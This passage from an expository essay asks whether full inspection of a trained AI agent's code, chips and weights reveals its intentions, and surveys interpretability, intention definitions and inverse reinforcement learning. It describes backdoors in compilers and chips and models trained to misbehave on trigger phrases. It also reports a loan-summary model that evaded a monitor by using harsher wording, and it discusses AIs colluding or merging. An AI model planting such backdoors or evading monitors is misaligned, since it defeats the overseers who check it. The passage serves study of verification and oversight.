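# Whether full transparency of code and hardware reveals a learned agent's intentions

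## What a complete inspection covers when the agent is a trained model

In the study of cooperation between AI agents, mutual transparency means that each agent can examine what the other runs on. It is of interest because a program can hand over a copy of itself for inspection, whereas a person who promises to keep a ceasefire cannot reveal their thoughts to back up the promise. Two programs that could check each other this way might keep agreements that people would need courts or long acquaintance to keep. Game theorists study the pure case as program equilibrium, in which the players are programs that can read one another's source code. AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026) covers this subject.

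The simplest programs in that theory are short texts that contain a rule. Today's AI agents are mostly trained models, whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers set by an automatic training process, called weights, and only in small part from rules that a person wrote. The weights include no written statement of what the model is trying to achieve. An agent that wants to rely on a trained model could therefore inspect every weight and still not know whether the model intends to keep its side of a bargain. People disagree about whether this is a limit of present tools or a lasting feature of trained models.

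### The trust regress

An inspector first has to know that the program being inspected is the one that runs. Ken Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how hard this is with a backdoor he planted in a compiler. A compiler translates source code, the text that programmers write, into a binary, the machine instructions that a processor carries out. Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, altered its C compiler so that whenever it translated the login program, it added a rule accepting a password he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second alteration that made the compiler insert both alterations into the binary whenever it translated its own source. He compiled this version once, installed the binary as the official compiler, and deleted both alterations from the source.

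From then on, the source code of the compiler and the login program was clean, but every new compiler built from the clean source still carried the backdoor, "with no trace in source anywhere". The attack worked, and Russ Cox returned to it forty years after the lecture in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023). Garcia's *trusting trust code* (2023) quotes a message from Cox saying that Thompson had mailed him the code.

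An inspector can compile the same source with a second, unrelated compiler and compare the results. This exposes the trick unless both compilers contain it. But the second compiler also needs checking, as do the operating system that displays the files and the chip it runs on. This is the trust regress, in which every tool that checks a system needs another tool to check it. Thompson expected bugs to be harder to detect at lower levels, and thought that a well-placed bug in microcode, the lowest layer of instructions inside a processor, would be "almost impossible to detect".

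A manufactured chip can differ physically from its design. Most firms that design chips no longer own a modern factory, so they send a layout file to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others, and must then check that the chip that comes back matches the file. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) examines how well this check can be done with an electron microscope. Designers assemble chips from a library of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each compute one simple function. In all four manufacturing generations studied, the researchers found pairs of cells that compute different functions but look the same, or nearly the same, in the images. Many of these pairs were logical opposites, such as a cell that outputs 1 when its two inputs differ and a cell that outputs 1 when they match. The researchers swapped such cells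 in the design of a small open processor to create a backdoor that gives an attacker unauthorized privileges.

Designers can defend against this trick by leaving out the cells that are easily confused, and more expensive imaging might tell some of them apart. But high-resolution inspection usually destroys the chip, so it can cover only a sample of a batch. Dorschel and colleagues also had to assume that the attacker can only swap cells, because they think no practical defence would stop an unrestricted one. Governments have had the same difficulty. According to the forum post *If you can't trust then verify*, the USA and Russia spent decades in arms-control talks without agreeing on a chip design that both could trust, though each felt safe enough with its own domestic chips.

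Recent AI systems give reason to ask whether the regress could end. In April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that Claude Mythos Preview could reconstruct plausible source code from a binary alone. The company then had the model search both the binary and the reconstructed source, and found vulnerabilities in closed-source browsers and operating systems. Thompson's backdoor was in the binary but not in the source, and an analyst that reads binaries fluently doesn't need the source. Such an analyst also runs on chips and compiled code, so its skill shortens the regress but doesn't obviously end it.

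Complete inspection is a hypothetical case in which the inspector can see the agent's program, hardware and weights, and knows that they are what actually runs. This is well beyond what inspectors can do now. Assuming it isolates the problem of trained models, because any remaining doubt about the agent cannot be about tampering.

### What the inspector holds

Consider an agent that bids in auctions for its owner. A programmer could write one in ten lines of Python:

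```
def next_bid(value, budget, rival_bids):
    limit = min(value, budget)
    if len(rival_bids) == 0:
        offer = 1
    else:
        offer = max(rival_bids) + 1
    if offer > limit:
        return "withdraw"
    else:
        return offer
```

The program receives the item's worth to the owner, the owner's budget and the rival bids so far. It offers one unit more than the highest rival, and withdraws once that would exceed either the worth or the budget. A reader can see from the code that the aim is to buy as cheaply as the competition allows, and never at a loss. If the owner has promised never to bid above the budget, a reader can check this by confirming that no route through the program returns an offer higher than `limit`. The descriptive names make the code faster to read, but a competent reader would manage without them.

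Now let a neural network play the same role. Its input x is a list of ten numbers: the worth, the budget and the last eight rival bids. A small network might pass them through one layer of 1,000 units:

h = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

bid = W₂h + b₂

Each unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and one further number, and replaces a negative total with zero. The last step combines the thousand totals into a bid. W₁, b₁, W₂ and b₂ hold the 12,001 weights. The thousand numbers in h are activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes for a particular input. The network computes new activations for each auction using the same weights.

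The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. A training program has the network bid in simulated auctions and scores the outcome, for example by profit. It then works out whether a slight increase in each weight would have raised or lowered the score, and moves the weight a little in the better direction. After enough rounds, the network bids well. The scoring rule is part of the training program and appears nowhere in the finished network. The only part of the network that a person wrote is two lines of arithmetic, which would be identical in a network that bids honestly and one that colludes with a rival, so the two would differ only in their 12,001 weights. A large language model has a more intricate design and many billions of weights, but training sets them in a broadly similar way.

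Chip layouts pose a similar problem. The layout file describes every shape on every layer of a chip, and Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer an ASIC* says "Everything the circuit does is in there", but nothing is labelled. An engineer can still work backwards towards the circuit description that somebody wrote in a programming-like language, whereas a network's weights were not derived from any such description.

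Program, hardware and weights are what a complete inspection delivers. A running agent depends on other things as well:

- its instructions, such as the text in which an operator tells a language model whom to bid for (the same weights can serve either side of an auction);
- its memory, including any notes that it keeps from earlier dealings;
- its tools, meaning the searches and outside programs whose results become new input;
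- later updates, since an owner can retrain or replace the weights the day after the inspection.

A thorough inspector would also ask for the agent's current instructions and memory, but could not inspect any that have yet to be written. This limit matters more for a language model than for the small bidding network, because a language model can learn new tasks from its input without any change to its weights. *Glass box learners want to be black box*, a forum essay, describes how much of this learning happens during deployment.

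### Four senses of "reveal"

In one sense, a model's weights reveal its behaviour, because the program, the weights, the input and any random numbers the program draws together determine the output. The weights therefore determine the model's dispositions, meaning what it would do in each possible situation, whatever the reason. Hardly anyone disputes this, but it doesn't tell an inspector what those dispositions are. Similarly, the rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, but a person can know the rules by heart without knowing the answer.

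An inspector with the weights can also run a copy of the agent in an invented auction where collusion would pay and watch what it bids. This gives definite answers about the situations the inspector tries, but the inspector can only extrapolate to others.

A proof can cover a whole range of inputs at once. For example, an inspector might prove from the weights that no input within certain bounds leads to a bid above the budget. Such a proof requires a specification, which is a statement of the property precise enough for a machine to check. A specification is harder to write for "negotiate in good faith" than for "never bid above the budget."

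In the most demanding sense, complete inspection means that an inspector could read the model's goals from its weights. A goal is an outcome that a system tends to bring about across varied situations, adjusting its actions to reach it. An intention is a goal the system is acting on now because of the outcome it expects. An inspector who could read the model's goals would have some idea of how it would act in situations that nobody thought to simulate or specify. A party to a long agreement would want this kind of inspection most, because circumstances will arise that the agreement's makers did not foresee.

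A few minutes of reading is enough to establish all of these for the ten-line bidder. An inspector of the network can establish one without the others, and can easily mistake it for another. Everything a model will do is "in the weights" in the sense that they fix how it responds to given inputs, but it doesn't follow that anyone can read a goal there.

### The argument and the case against it

The case for doubting that complete inspection reveals intentions has four premises:

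1. A complete inspection settles which computation the counterpart runs.
2. Nobody wrote a trained model's goals into it in readable form, so an inspector has to infer them.
3. The inference is underdetermined, in that more than one goal fits everything the inspector has, or else it is unreliable with the methods available.
4. The counterpart's future behaviour also depends on inputs that it has not yet received and changes that nobody has yet made, and these lie outside the inspection.

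If all four premises hold, an agent can verify everything about its counterpart's machine and still lack good grounds for a belief about what the counterpart intends or will do next year. The first premise is true by assumption, and the second describes how training works. The dispute is mostly over the third, which claims both that the methods for reading the evidence are unreliable and that the evidence fits several goals equally well. The first claim is much weaker because the methods can improve. If the second is true, better methods for reading the same evidence will not show which goal the agent has. The fourth premise concerns conduct more than present intention, so it would hold even if an inspector could read the agent's current goals perfectly.

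The opposing view starts from a point granted in the first premise, that everything in a trained model that could hold a hidden goal is open to inspection. If one model will cheat and another will not, given the same instructions and inputs, then some difference in their weights accounts for it, and a complete inspection exposes that difference. The inspector can also stop the model mid-calculation, record every activation, rerun the calculation a million times with one number changed each time, and note which changes make the model break a promise it would otherwise keep. No human negotiator could ever be examined this closely. On this view, an inspector who has all of that and cannot find the goal needs to get better at interpreting the data, and AI systems are quickly improving at this.

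Some evidence from ordinary software suggests that an inspector can misjudge a program even with all the necessary information available. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in open-source server programs and gave AI agents only the compiled binaries. The best model that February, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 49% of the tasks. In one case it found the function that ran an attacker's commands but mistook it for a legitimate feature and didn't check where the commands came from. The binary contained the information needed to correct the mistake. Two months later, Anthropic was reporting real vulnerabilities found through the same kind of reading.

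This is a good reply to the charge of unreliability, and an argument based on the clumsiness of present tools will probably weaken as they improve. The reply is weaker against the charge of underdetermination. The backdoor case had a definite answer because a person had put it there and a reader could trace the path from the network to the command. Whether a set of weights determines one goal in the same way depends on facts about trained models, not on the reader's skill. And no reader, however skilled, can find in today's weights an instruction that the owner will write next month.

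Both views developed largely on LessWrong, an online forum with a long history of discussing advanced AI. Wei Dai's 2019 post *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* gives the optimistic one. Dai thought AIs would likely coordinate far more easily than people do, for example by merging into a single agent with a combined utility function (a rule that scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them), and traced discussion of the idea back to at least 2009. In much of the early discussion, people pictured an advanced AI as an orderly program with its goals stated inside it, so that reading its source code would be nearly the same as reading its goals, as it is for the ten-line bidder.

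In February 2023, when the leading systems were neural networks, *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* questioned the inference. AIs looked less and less likely to have explicit utility functions, and reading one another's source code sounded like people coordinating "by looking at each other's MRI scans". The comparison understates the inspector's access, since a scan is a blurred picture of a brain, while weights are exact and an inspector can run them. It is more accurate in suggesting that an inspector can have the data without understanding it. Joey Marcellino made a related point about proofs, noting that the "source code" will probably be a neural network and that it is unclear whether formal reasoning about one is computationally feasible.

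Commenters on both posts discussed more capable AIs. One commenter on the 2023 post expected sufficiently intelligent systems to see the gains from coordination and overcome the obstacles, possibly by solving interpretability, the problem of explaining what happens inside a network. Another thought self-improving AIs would probably end up with explicit values, which are less prone to drift. Even without explicit values, this commenter added, two AIs could jointly build a successor whose values were a compromise between their own. A commenter replying to Marcellino guessed that superintelligences late in their development would no longer be neural networks like today's.

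Only the prediction about interpretability supports the claim that a trained model's goals can be read from the model. In the others, the agents stop being trained models or hand their affairs to something more legible, and the second premise would not apply to the resulting agents. But someone has to carry out the conversion. If the counterpart writes down explicit values for its successor, the other agent will want to know whether the counterpart had been acting on those values, and the evidence for that is in the old weights.

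## What an intention would be in a trained model

An inspector needs to know what would count as a goal before looking for one in a set of weights. An auction agent, for example, might be disposed to withdraw whenever a particular rival enters. All its dispositions together make up its policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of each action a in each situation s.

The agent may withdraw because its goal is to let the rival win, or because training left it with a reflex triggered by the rival's name. An inspector could tell which by forbidding withdrawal. An agent with the goal would look for another way to lose, such as always bidding one unit less than the rival, while an agent with only the reflex would not. A goal is therefore a pattern across many dispositions, in which the actions vary and the outcome stays the same.

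An intention connects a goal to a particular act. An agent that wants a rival to win an auction might still withdraw because it has run out of money. It intends to help the rival by withdrawing only if it withdraws because it expects the rival to win as a result.

Having a goal is a matter of degree. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari, who drew on American case law about intent. A system scores 0 if its behaviour is purely reactive, 1 if it can restate a goal but easily loses track of it, and 3 if it keeps the goal through distractions. The scale doesn't settle what makes it true that a network acted *because* of an outcome it expected, and philosophers and computer scientists give different answers to that question.

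### Useful prediction or inner state

The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed one answer, starting with *Intentional Systems* (1971). People can predict a system from the laws of physics, or from what its maker designed it to do. They can also treat it as a rational agent, work out what it believes and wants, and predict that it will do what makes sense given both. Dennett called this last method the intentional stance. He thought that any system people can predict this way has beliefs and goals in the only sense that matters, "whatever its innards" (*Precis of the intentional stance*, 1988).

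As the forum essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance* summarises Dennett's view, there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent, but there is an objective fact about how well the stance predicts it, so goals are not a matter of taste. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) compared beliefs with centres of gravity. Nobody can take the centre of gravity out of a chair, but engineers get the right answers when they calculate with it. Dennett thought this made it a good abstract object, and therefore real.

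A common complaint is that the stance attributes goals too freely, since it lets us say that a thermostat "wants" the room at 20 degrees. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a "unity condition", by which talk of goals is legitimate only where it ties together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. A thermostat fails this condition because one simple mechanism explains everything it does. The auction agent might pass, since withdrawing, underbidding and tipping off the rival are different acts with only the outcome in common.

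In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) show why a condition of this kind matters. They prove that every system can be consistently interpreted as an agent with beliefs and a goal, and that any deterministic system has an interpretation on which its behaviour is the only optimal one. In that interpretation, the system believes that doing anything else would remove all chance of success. They acknowledge that this description is uninformative, and their framework doesn't yet include a way to rank interpretations. An inspector who finds a goal that fits a system's behaviour has therefore learned very little unless that goal also helps predict something.

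On the rival view, a goal is a distinct state inside the system. Some philosophers similarly think that believing something means having an internal structure that represents it, perhaps a sentence in a language of thought. If goals are like this, an inspector could locate one and perhaps change the system's behaviour by altering it.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) side with Dennett and give two examples of systems whose behaviour has no corresponding internal part. One is an enormous table that stores a language model's answers to a fixed set of questions. Some of the answers might count as deceptive, but no pattern in the stored entries would distinguish them from the rest. The other is a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to open a line for another. The program may have no component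 for discovered attacks, because it finds each one separately by searching through possible moves. The researchers don't think language models work in quite these ways, but the examples show that attributing a goal to a system can predict its behaviour very well even when no part of the system corresponds to that goal.

### Intention as a reason for acting

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give "because" a precise meaning. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Intuitively, he intends to collect the money but not to destroy the car. To test whether an agent intends an outcome, they suppose the outcome is guaranteed whatever the agent does, and ask whether some other action would then be just as good for the agent. Bob would leave the garage alone if he were certain to get the money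 anyway, but he would still light the fire if the car were certain to burn anyway.

Invented numbers show how this works. Let the money be worth 10 to Bob and the garage 3, so that the fire gives him 7 and doing nothing gives him 0. With the money guaranteed, doing nothing gives him 10, which beats 7, so the money was a reason for the fire. With the loss of the car guaranteed, doing nothing still gives him 0. In symbols, the condition is

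E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U with Y held at Y_π in W]

Here π is the policy the agent follows, π̂ is an alternative it could have followed, and U is its total utility. Y is a set of variables that includes the outcome in question, and Y_π is the values they take under π. W is the set of circumstances, determined by chance, in which those values are guaranteed. Y and W must be minimal, meaning that the inequality fails for any smaller sets. This prevents Y from including the car as well as the money. Y can contain several variables because people often have several reasons, none sufficient alone, as when someone gives to charity to help others, look good and save tax.

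Two consequences matter for an inspector. First, an agent intends its means as well as its ends, so a robot that resists being switched off in order to fetch coffee intends to resist. Second, an agent's intentions depend on its own expectations. In an old philosophical example, Louis is driving to kill his uncle when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not intend that death, because he did not know who was in the road.

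The agent's own expectations are hard to examine, so Ward and colleagues add a version that needs only behaviour. Write Γ(M) for the policy that a system adopts in a world M. The system behaviourally intends an outcome if

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with Y held at Y_π in W)

again with Y and W minimal. In plain terms, the inspector guarantees the outcome and looks for a change in what the system does. They apply this to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin normally lies at the right-hand end of the level. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of one such agent, it carried on running to the right, so it had not been running in order to get the coin. An agent that had trained with coins in many places did change course. The same method works on language models. GPT-4 told a user with a suspected heart attack to call for help and not to treat himself, but recommended aspirin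 once the user added that an ambulance was on its way. By this test, it had intended to get him medical attention.

The behavioural version provably agrees with the original if the system behaves optimally under every such change to its world and changes its policy only when the new one is strictly better. No current language model meets these conditions, and Ward and colleagues say it is unclear how closely they hold.

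### Goal-directedness as a score

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. A system is goal-directed towards a utility function U to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimising U" predicts its actions better than chance does. For a single decision among n actions,

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π[log π′(a|s) − log(1/n)]

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. The candidates π′ represent pursuit of U at every level of skill. For each average score an agent could reach, the candidate is the most random policy that reaches it, which avoids assuming anything else about the agent. For a series of decisions, MEG is the sum of the terms.

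Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best candidate also gives that move a probability of 0.8, so its average log-probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or about −0.50. A coin toss gets log ½, about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest value possible with two choices, and one that moves at random scores 0.

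A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues mention this in a footnote and suggest making the score negative for anything that does worse than chance. An agent assessing a counterpart would want this change, because without it a counterpart that reliably ruins its partner counts as no less directed towards the partner's profit than one that reliably protects it.

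The choice of variables causes more trouble. Any deterministic system is perfectly goal-directed towards producing its own outputs, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would mean little. A low score may only mean that the inspector chose the wrong variables. The score also depends on the situations the system encounters, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves lead them to different places. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that reverse-engineering the network could one day avoid these problems by identifying the variables that its algorithm actually works towards.

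### Can anyone measure a goal objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can. They begin by removing the cheese, or replacing it with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. Every route is then equally good, so wandering at random is optimal. This poses little problem for the formula, because when all actions have the same expected utility, every candidate policy is random and the score is zero, as it should be.

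Rajcic and Søgaard's argument from detail is more fundamental. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just food, and it might or might not still go for the cheese if it could only eat it later. Adding a condition to any goal makes a narrower one, and they see no general way to tell which of the two a system has. For a party to a truce, the goals to tell apart might be "keep the truce" and "keep the truce while the other side is strong".

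The grid also contains a second mouse. If it sees the first mouse walking away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the first mouse is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. To do that, it needs a model of the first mouse's model of it. The calculation grows exponentially, and two agents that inspect each other face much the same problem.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system doesn't settle what its goals are, because different mechanisms can implement the same goal and part of a goal may lie outside the system. A mouse that searches for something yellow is looking for cheese only in a world where the yellow thing is cheese. They therefore doubt methods like the one in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024), which trains a classifier to detect signs of goal-directedness in a language model's activations. As a demonstration, they trained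 up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and used a second program to predict each network's task from its raw weights. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness shows how well a system fits a modelling framework, not a property of the system alone.

Parts of this prove less than they seem to. An exponential calculation may take too long to carry out and still have an answer. The second program failed when it treated the weights as a list of numbers, but an inspector could have run each network on examples from both tasks and seen which ones it sorted correctly.

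The best reply to the rest of Rajcic and Søgaard's argument is that goals can be relative to a description without being subjective. Velocity is relative too. A passenger's speed depends on whether one measures it from the train or the platform, but everyone who measures from the same place gets the same figure. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes this point about formal measures, which make the interpretation explicit and relate it to named candidate goals. The problem of detail then becomes manageable, at least in principle. If two candidate goals ever lead to different acts, an inspector can look for a situation that separates them, such as one in which the other party to the truce is weak. If they never do, someone who relies only on the counterpart's conduct doesn't need to choose between them. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools if the assumptions are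 explicit. Their argument still shows that an inspector has to supply the candidate goals, because no score provides them.

Behaviour alone can also mislead because a system may fail to reach its goal through ignorance. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, walk through small mazes to a marked square, and used its activations to reconstruct a rough map of where it believed it and the square were. On average, 82.5% of its moves were optimal on the reconstructed map, as were 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze. Some of this agreement must be chance, because in an open grid two of the four possible moves often lead closer to the target. Simple changes to the activations also did not reliably change the moves, so the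 map may not be what guides the model. Finally, Arghal and colleagues recovered a belief about where the square was, which is easier than discovering an unstated goal, and the prompt had already told the model its goal.

### Hard cases

Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from research on animals, and their examples are a good test of the definitions. The stick insect, at the bottom of the scale, fools predators with the shape of its body. The insect would look the same even if a bird were already certain to take it for a twig. It chooses nothing, so its disguise involves no intention or goal under either definition.

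A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden, has given its owner a false belief. The dog presumably wouldn't whine if the door were already open, so by Ward and colleagues' test it whined to get the door open. To find out whether it also meant to mislead, Smith and colleagues propose testing it with an owner who is plainly sceptical. If the dog carries on regardless, it has probably just learned that whining leads to the garden. Only deception like a poker player's bluff involves an intention to create a false belief. The bluff depends on what the player thinks the opponent will make of it, and the player wouldn't bother if the cards were visible.

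A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice looks treacherous, but it is probably closer to the dog, or to something simpler still, because it would most likely give Alice the wrong answer even if she already believed it. Researchers have also trained models to misbehave when a trigger phrase appears, and Smith and colleagues question whether this is strategy or only a conditioned reflex. In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications and earned reward for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in harsher language. That could be a plan to get past the monitor or a habit of tone, and we can't tell which from the summaries alone. A reflex may be as dangerous as a plan to someone relying on the counterpart. A model might break a truce whenever it reads a certain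 phrase, without intending anything, and an inspector who looked only for hostile goals would pass it.

Intentions are harder to identify when a model is role-playing. A well-known honesty benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the style of a novel, describing its own rigid posture before assuring the President that all was well. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The benchmark counts the answer as dishonest, but an actor doesn't deceive anyone by speaking false lines. Other prompts seem to change what the model believes. When told that it was Qwen, a different company's model, Gemini maintained this under most questioning, and Smith and colleagues think it may have been answering honestly. As with Louis, the intention depends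 on what the agent thinks it is doing. But a model that thinks it is playing a treacherous negotiator in a story could still harm a real counterpart who receives its messages.

### Two unknowns at once

These cases are all hard because the observer has only the model's actions and must infer its beliefs and desires together. Any two of the three allow a reasonable guess at the third. With animals, an observer can largely take the desires for granted, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most of them, and infer beliefs from actions. Nobody has a comparable list for language models, and a change of prompt can alter their beliefs. Different combinations of beliefs and desires can therefore explain the same actions.

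An example from Ward and colleagues shows that the behavioural test can leave a model's intention unclear. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him to make explosives. Two explanations fit both responses. GPT-4 may have failed to recognise the instructions until he named the substance, in which case it had misunderstood the situation and did not intend to teach him. Or it may have recognised them all along, and the name made avoiding harm outweigh being helpful, in which case teaching him may have been intentional.

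More evidence can narrow the plausible interpretations of what a model believes or intends. A person is easiest to catch in a lie when their actions contradict their words. A chatbot's words are its only actions, so if it contradicts itself, it isn't obvious which statement, if either, reflects what it believes. An agent that spends money or moves files gives an observer more evidence, because its actions can be compared with its words. Some indeterminacy will remain, as it does with people. Someone who says "I left my keycard at home" may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket, and people don't generally expect a brain scan to reveal one.

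### What the inspector is looking for

If goals are distinct internal states, the counterpart either has the goal of keeping the bargain or lacks it, and the answer is somewhere in the data from a complete inspection. An inspector who found such a state would still have to show that it drives the agent's behaviour, since a network can represent a goal, such as somebody else's, without pursuing it.

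Under Ward and colleagues' definition, there is also a fact to find about what the counterpart intends, provided that it has something like a model of cause and effect and uses it to choose. The inspector then has to discover what the counterpart expects to happen, or guarantee outcomes and see what changes. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives the inspector a number for each candidate goal over a stated range of situations, but the inspector has to think of the right candidates.

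For Dennett, there is no further fact beyond the predictions. If two accounts of the counterpart's goals predict its conduct equally well, the inspector hasn't missed anything by failing to choose between them. The weights are still useful because they can improve the predictions. Rajcic and Søgaard would give up the search for goals and instead watch how agents behave in realistic simulations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is even more sceptical, finding no strong evidence that language models have the intentionality or agency that people attribute to them. An inspector who agrees can still ask what a model will do.

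On these last views, asking whether the agent intends to keep a bargain amounts to asking whether it will keep the bargain in the situations that arise. Another party to the bargain may accept this substitution, because it cared about intentions mainly as a guide to conduct. But that party wanted a guide for situations it could not foresee, and a pattern in the agent's past behaviour helps there only if the pattern continues.

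## Why one set of weights can fit several goals

An inspector has to infer an agent's goal from something observable, and the most obvious evidence is the agent's conduct.

### From conduct to reward

In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a training program searches for a policy that earns a high total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the policy and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell presented algorithms for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They hoped the method would help machines learn skills from examples and scientists find out what natural systems are optimising.

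Ng and Russell found that many different reward functions make the same policy optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal, so it fits whatever the agent does. To choose among the candidates, they picked the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule gives a definite answer but adds no evidence that the answer is right.

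Some of the ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change what the agent prefers. In other cases, the observer has seen too little of the agent's behavior. An agent that has only bid in auctions where winning was profitable might be pursuing wins or profits, and an auction for an overpriced item would show which.

With enough variety, an observer can sometimes recover the reward almost completely. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that choose better actions more often but not always. For a single choice between A and B, such an agent might follow the rule

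P(A) / P(B) = exp(R(A) − R(B))

Suppose the logarithm of an agent's odds of picking A over B equals the difference in their worth to the agent. If it picks A 73% of the time, the logarithm of 0.73/0.27 is about 1, so A is worth one unit more than B. The observer must know that the agent follows this rule, because an agent that favoured the *worse* option to the same degree would also pick A 73% of the time if A were worth one unit less. When choices have later consequences, the observer also needs to see the agent in sufficiently different environments, or with two different degrees of patience about future rewards.

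### Splitting a policy in two

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer about an agent's preferences without knowing how it chooses. They were thinking of an AI that tries to learn what people want, but their argument applies to any policy. They divide the agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) explains the agent's policy π if p(R) = π.

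"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is short because one possible planner outputs that policy whatever reward function it receives. Running a copy of the agent in every possible situation wouldn't help an inspector identify the reward function, because the proof already assumes an observer who knows the whole policy.

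Consider an agent that can keep a truce or break it, and always keeps it. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Reward for keeping | Reward for breaking | How the agent chooses | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward | Keeps |
| Perverse planner | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward | Keeps |
| Fixed habit | 0 | 0 | Keeps, whatever the rewards | Keeps |

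The second agent prefers to break the truce but always chooses the worst action for its own goal. Adding situations doesn't rule it out. If the agent also breaks the truce whenever its partner has broken it first, the observer can assign a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to the alternative, and the perfect planner still fits. Reversing the signs of the rewards makes the perverse planner fit too.

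The three agents act alike now, but they could diverge if somebody changed them. If the owner installed a new planner that always takes the highest reward, the first agent would still keep the truce, the second would start to break it, and the third would have no reason to do either. The difference would also matter to two AIs that wanted to build a joint successor from their combined goals, because they would have to decide which rewards to copy. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy the successor followed, some reward function that fits the evidence would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

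### Why simplicity doesn't help

The perverse planner looks contrived, and scientists usually prefer simpler hypotheses to contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the planner and the reward. If the shortest program for the agent's policy has 10,000 characters, no planner-reward pair can be much shorter, because applying the planner to the reward produces the policy. The fixed habit comes very close to this minimum, because it needs only the policy program and a line setting the reward to zero. The perfect planner with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does is nearly as short. Turning any pair into its perverse twin takes only two minus signs, so the difference in length is too small to distinguish a goal from its opposite.

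A sensible account of a person would be longer, because it would have to specify which actions express what they want, which are mistakes, and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner would have to include the sizes of such effects. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that no short program could derive these details from the policy. They point out that people from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and that the same person may change their mind when somebody argues with them. The result also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible account is the shortest.

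A preference for simplicity helps to find the program but doesn't settle which part of it to call the goal. Goals make descriptions shorter. "Search for moves that lead to checkmate" is much shorter than a list of everything a chess program would play, so a preference for simplicity would favour a program that contains such a search. But an observer could still treat the whole program, including the search, as the planner and pair it with a reward of zero.

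People routinely attribute preferences to one another and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observation. One such assumption is that a goal is an outcome a system tends to bring about across varied situations. Under this definition, an agent that reliably keeps the truce counts as aiming to keep it, which excludes the perverse planner.

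Assumptions about an agent's skill are riskier. An observer who expects competence with occasional random slips will mistake a systematic error for a preference. For example, if a bug makes a bidder withdraw in the fifth round, the bidder would seem to dislike winning late. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out how far an agent can depart from each standard model of choice before an observer using that model draws faulty conclusions about the agent's rewards.

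### Does the mechanism settle it?

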